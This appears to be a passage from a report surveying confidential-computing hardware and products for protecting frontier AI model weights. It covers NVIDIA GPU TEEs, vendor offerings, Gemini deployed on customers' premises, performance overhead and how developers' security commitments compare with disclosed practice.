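NVIDIA shipped confidential computing on its H100 accelerator, part of the Hopper generation, in July 2023, and elsiejang1 dates general availability to 2024. Microsoft began a preview of Azure virtual machines with confidential H100s in November 2023. Redmond Channel Partner (2023) reported that Microsoft promoted them partly as a way to keep others from seeing the weights of customers' models. According to elsiejang1, some control messages between the processor and the H100 stay unencrypted, and the timing of memory transfers could reveal information.

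Cloud access to the next generation, Blackwell, took longer. NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024, and in April 2026 Google was offering a preview of its Confidential G4 virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. Buck, in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, called this the first confidential Blackwell service in the cloud. Google Cloud pairs these GPUs with AMD processors that have their own TEE. NVIDIA describes protection across several GPUs as a feature of its larger HGX B200 and B300 systems, so the G4 machines probably suit smaller models better than frontier ones.

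The evidence for Rubin, the generation after that, is a plan from the cloud company CoreWeave, which announced in October 2026 that it "intends" to extend NVIDIA's third version of confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. The first such system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, was due in CoreWeave's cloud in the last quarter of the year. CoreWeave plans to start with selected servers that customers rent whole and to add other kinds of service later.

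Accelerators from NVIDIA's rivals are further behind. In early 2026, elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA documented confidential computing on the accelerator itself. Gekker and colleagues list AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Trainium among the hardware that engineers can work with today, but they pair those chips with AMD's processor TEE and Amazon's Nitro system, which protect the machine around the accelerator. AMD, Google or Amazon may have added features since early 2026.

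### Products that protect weights

Corvex, a cloud company, launched Secure Model Weights on 12 March 2026 to protect weights during inference on third-party servers. According to BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*, it combines NVIDIA's confidential computing with the trusted execution environment in Intel's processors and checks the hardware's attestation before decrypting the model. It builds on Confidential Containers, the open-source software that NVIDIA's reference design also uses.

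Corvex also protects the key exchange with ML-KEM, an encryption method meant to resist the quantum attacks that could break RSA and elliptic-curve transport keys. ML-KEM does not protect against someone who extracts the weights or an attestation key from a chip.

BriefGlance says the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but the H100 does not encrypt its memory while it runs, so the strength of the protection depends on which GPU the customer rents. BriefGlance names no frontier developer as a customer and lists the pace of adoption as something to watch.

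The security company Fortanix (2026) made a closely related offer on 19 October. Its software now works with Confidential Containers on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Fortanix is developing plug-ins to connect the containers to its services for attested key release. Its key service can run as a cluster, so one machine's failure does not stop every model that needs a key.

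Fortanix proposes running proprietary models from frontier labs on customers' own premises, including sites cut off from the internet, without exposing the owner's intellectual property. This is weight binding, though Fortanix does not call it that. The announcement lists more than 20 supporters, including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and several companies that sell their own speech models, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The listed companies "support the advancement of secure enterprise AI adoption", which is a much weaker statement than saying that they protect their models this way.

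Outside validation of the product is limited. Frontier Research's *Fortanix Makes Kubernetes AI Earn Its Keys. The Trust Perimeter Just Moved* (2026) reports that Cisco validated it as a public preview on a single server. That test cannot show how well the product would work in a large service, which would have to attest many servers, replace failed ones and deliver keys to all of them without interruption.

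By the end of the year, Spectro Cloud had also combined Fortanix's service with PaletteAI, its product for setting up AI systems in companies' own data centres. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (1 December 2026) describes this combination, in which Fortanix's service attests the processor, the GPU and the firmware. The new product in that announcement is an early preview of software for supervising AI agents. It keeps passwords and keys away from the agents and records what they do, which is a different task from keeping a model's weights away from the server's owner.

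Some of CoreWeave's controls do not depend on the Rubin systems. Customers can encrypt stored data with keys from their own key service, which can require attestation before releasing the keys. A model developer renting CoreWeave's servers could use these tools to build attested key release. But CoreWeave describes the stored-data keys and the protection of data in use as separate layers, and part of the second was still only planned in October.

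OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is still a developer preview, and Help Net Security describes no customer using it with a valuable model.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google has the best-documented deployment of a closed frontier model on customer-owned hardware. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April 2025 that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that operates in a customer's own building. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that on 27 August 2025 Gemini became generally available in the air-gapped version, which has no outside connection, and entered preview in the connected version. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecommunications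 company KDDI among the early adopters.

TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model available to run in customers' own data centres. In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its latest models this way.

The customer buys and maintains hardware that Google has certified, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) adds that Dell's technicians install the servers in the customer's building. A deployment can be a single machine about 26 centimetres high that draws up to 11 kilowatts, as specified in Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*.

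Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* contains the clearest first-hand statement about the weights. Its one-line description of a tutorial says that confidential virtual machines and remote attestation protect "model weights and prompt data in use". Other accounts are vaguer. NVIDIA wrote in April 2025 that its technology protected "sensitive code in the Gemini models", and IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* (2025) reported that model owners could guard against unauthorised access or tampering. A year later, Buck mentioned only prompts and fine-tuning data when describing how the technology protects Gemini. Google's statement is the most authoritative because Google owns the weights, and it is enough to place the connected version on the fourth step.

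The statement alone does not establish attested key release, because a system can attest its software and encrypt its memory while the weights or their key can still be obtained another way.

Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection for the connected version so that Intel's attestation service can keep verifying the state of the virtual machines and the software around them. This goes further than the single check at startup that NVIDIA describes as typical. With this design, a lost connection could interrupt a customer's service. AIGovTool had a similar dependence on the custodian's server.

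An air-gapped machine cannot use this method, because it has no connection to Google or Intel. It would need a key service on the customer's site, or keys that Google had installed in advance. Either way, the customer would physically possess the equipment that controls access to the weights. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes such a machine, made by Dell with eight NVIDIA GPUs and "confidential computing protections". It entered preview in April 2026, with general availability expected in June or July. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers Gemini in both connected and air-gapped form. According to the article's original headline, the model vanishes when someone unplugs the server. That would fit a design that keeps decrypted weights only in memory, which would still have to store an encrypted copy or reload the model from elsewhere after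 every power cut.

Google also gives up some of the control that the early proposals included, such as AIGovTool's request budget. Dell describes the Gemini licence as a fixed price per server, without usage limits or tracking. The hardware may stop a customer from copying the model, but the licence lets the customer use it as much as the server allows. A customer could therefore collect a very large number of answers for distillation.

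Google's account does not show that Gemini's weights would stay protected during a long physical attack by a customer with a laboratory. Google may consider the risk acceptable because its customers sign contracts and depend on it for updates. It could also limit its losses by offering only models whose theft it could tolerate.

### OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that major collaborations were under way to bring confidential computing to production inference, between Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure and between Amazon and Anthropic on AWS. They did not give dates or say which models or what share of each company's servers the projects cover. Some of them work for Irregular, which designed a confidential inference system with Anthropic, so they were in a good position to know. Without confirmation from the companies, however, this is evidence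 only that development was in progress.

Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* had already announced an upcoming preview of a related offering in the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. It appeared as Azure's confidential GPU machines were moving to general availability, so it dates from about 2024. Roughly two years later, Gekker and colleagues still described the work with OpenAI as ongoing. A customer preview would not necessarily have bound OpenAI's weights to hardware, since customers mainly want such a service to protect their own data.

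OpenAI also spreads its computing across several clouds. Buck reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was running some of its most demanding inference, including for ChatGPT, on large NVIDIA systems in Google's cloud. The article promotes confidential computing for Gemini and for the G4 machines but does not mention it in connection with OpenAI. Even if the work on Azure succeeded, OpenAI would need equivalent protection at every other site that holds the same weights.

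Gekker and colleagues describe the gap between demonstrations and production systems as "substantial" and name several obstacles. Managing keys for many machines is complicated, and developers have to fit attestation into the automated systems that release new software. Engineers also lack monitoring tools that work without exposing protected data, and incident teams have to investigate enclaves whose contents they are not supposed to see.

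### Systems built for users' data

Many services that advertise confidential AI protect the customer's data from the provider. In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate inference service. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see the customer's data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). It plans to publish the software that runs the service so that auditors can check that it does not record or export prompts. The product is meant to keep the customer's data secret, but the same enclave may also give Cohere's weights some protection.

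Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing let a phone or an app send personal data to a larger model on the company's servers without exposing the data to the company's staff. The company controls both the weights and the servers, so there is no outside chip owner to restrain. These systems show that attested inference can work in consumer products, but attested inference alone does not bind the weights to the hardware.

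Users cannot always tell whether the advertised protection is active. In a survey by Fortanix and Atomik Research, 93 percent of AI leaders understood that ordinary encryption does not protect data during processing, but only half could fully verify that protection was in place during inference. Fortanix sells products that address this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

### The cost in speed

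NVIDIA claims that confidential inference on Blackwell runs at "up to 98%" of normal performance. The claim comes from its own tests of Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on an HGX B300 server. The model's weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, took up about 400 GB. The model ran in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TEE, using SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. NVIDIA compared the number of tokens each GPU produced per second with confidential mode on and off, keeping other conditions the same. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

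| Simultaneous requests | Change with 1,024-token prompts | Change with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| 8 | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| 16 | −5.3% | −2.8% |
| 32 | −6.3% | −1.0% |
| 64 | −6.2% | −2.3% |
| 128 | −7.5% | −3.5% |
| 256 | −4.6% | −3.6% |

Only two of the 14 results reach 98 percent. The average is about 96 percent, and the lowest is 92.5 percent. At 92.5 percent, an operator would need about 8 percent more GPUs to serve the same number of users. For a company with billions of dollars' worth of accelerators, that is a large expense, though small compared with the value of a stolen model. The median time per token also increased by 0.9 to 8.1 percent.

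NVIDIA attributes the losses to two causes. The CPU has to send each unit of work to the GPU securely, which adds a delay that matters most when the units are small. The encrypted connection between the two also carries less data per second. Engineers reduced the first problem by grouping more operations into each launch, and they rescheduled some data transfers so that the GPU did not have to wait for them.

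These results may not carry over to other systems. NVIDIA used a released version of SGLang with two code changes, so an operator with different software might see larger losses. The unprotected baseline server ran without an SGLang option called symmetric memory, and NVIDIA does not say how much faster that option would have made it. NVIDIA also lists the time until the first token, a delay that chatbot users notice, among its measurements but gives no figures for it in the results table.

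The tests covered steady operation but not startup time. Loading a model moves all its weights to the GPUs over the slower encrypted connection, so startup could slow down more than inference. That would matter to an operator that often moves models between servers as demand changes.

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues were still calling for benchmarks across different hardware, models and workloads. Groups other than the chip maker would have to run them to settle how much overhead the protection adds in practice.

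*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, by the security company CENSUS, describes the company's evaluation of H100s and Intel's TEE on Google Cloud. CENSUS built the whole attestation process and investigated whether one chain of trust could cover both the processor and the GPU. This was an independent test of commercial equipment under realistic conditions, but it does not reach the fifth step because it did not test a service holding a frontier developer's weights.

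### Training and systems larger than one server

Training exposes the weights for much longer than loading a finished model does, and it also involves valuable data and intermediate versions. According to elsiejang1, the H100 generation does not support confidential computing for large-scale training, and Blackwell is only beginning to address this. Gekker and colleagues found that current efforts focus mainly on inference. They propose starting with confidential fine-tuning and designing secure systems for full training runs. A developer that deploys a model in TEEs today therefore probably trained it on machines where the weights were readable.

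NVIDIA's limit of eight GPUs still allows some frontier inference to be protected, because eight B300s together have more than 2 TB of memory, enough for the weights of a 1 TB model. But developers also use much larger systems, which can serve more users at lower cost. The systems OpenAI rents from Google connect up to 72 GPUs in one rack.

Training clusters are even larger. Google's planned Rubin clusters could connect up to 80,000 GPUs at one site and 960,000 across several, according to Buck. Protecting such a cluster would require encrypted links and attestation for every accelerator that handles the weights, and a way to replace failed chips without stopping the run.

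Companies have announced parts of this. Dell writes that its platform for Gemini supports clusters of several servers. This shows that the servers can work together, but not that confidential computing covers the data they exchange. CoreWeave encrypts traffic on the network that links its sites, which protects the weights from someone tapping a cable. An intruder on a server at either end could still read the weights if that server did not protect them. The first Rubin system that CoreWeave plans to offer appears from its name to be another eight-GPU machine.

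### Commitments compared with disclosed practice

All three leading American developers have endorsed confidential computing for accelerators, some more firmly than others. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework lists TPUs with confidential computing at its highest security level, where weights should be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally", meaning that even several employees acting together should not normally be able to read them. elsiejang1 roughly equates this level with RAND's SL5.

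Google's documented protection for Gemini's weights uses Intel and NVIDIA technology on customers' premises, not the TPUs named in the framework. This makes commercial sense because Google has the least control over physical access to machines on customers' premises. The documentation does not show that the data centres where Google trains and serves its best models meet its 2024 description.

Anthropic's safety policy has used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stronger protection as models become more dangerous. Gekker and colleagues write that frontier safety policies require enhanced security for models at ASL-4 and above, "possibly including confidential computing". By this account, Anthropic would have to reach a certain level of security but could do so without confidential computing. Its 2025 paper with Pattern Labs describes how it might use TEEs, and its reported work with Amazon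 suggests that it is trying to do so. Gaps in the documented protection of Amazon's own accelerators are an obstacle.

In its 2024 post, OpenAI called for research and investment but set no date for using the confidential GPUs it asked for. Its reported collaboration with Microsoft is consistent with the goal of using them but does not show that OpenAI has reached it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since 2024, so the early wording is best read as a record of what they wanted at the time. Gekker and colleagues cite statements from the three companies as evidence that each independently reached the same view of the technology, but they cite no completed deployment by any of the companies. A developer might have deployed the technology and kept it secret, because a detailed description could help attackers.

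### Modules, governance chips and treaties

The more ambitious hardware is still well short of production, according to the most recent descriptions. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still called the secure weight module a proposed device and expected it to take several more years to finish. Governance chips have progressed slightly further, to partial prototypes, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described full versions as unavailable for most hardware in April 2026. The treaty schemes remain research proposals, and the published designs do not describe any two states using one to verify where a model's weights are.

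These accounts support the claim that no secure weight module, flexHEG chip or treaty scheme had a publicly documented deployment when they were written. They are not based on a systematic search for every project, and they cannot rule out secret deployments. A chip maker could be testing a module under a confidentiality agreement, and an intelligence agency could have built one for its own models. Secrecy is less plausible for a binding rule on all developers, because nearly every buyer of advanced accelerators would have to receive the new chips. Two governments could privately test a verification scheme on a few machines, but a working agreement would require inspections and a register of chips, which would involve many people in both countries.
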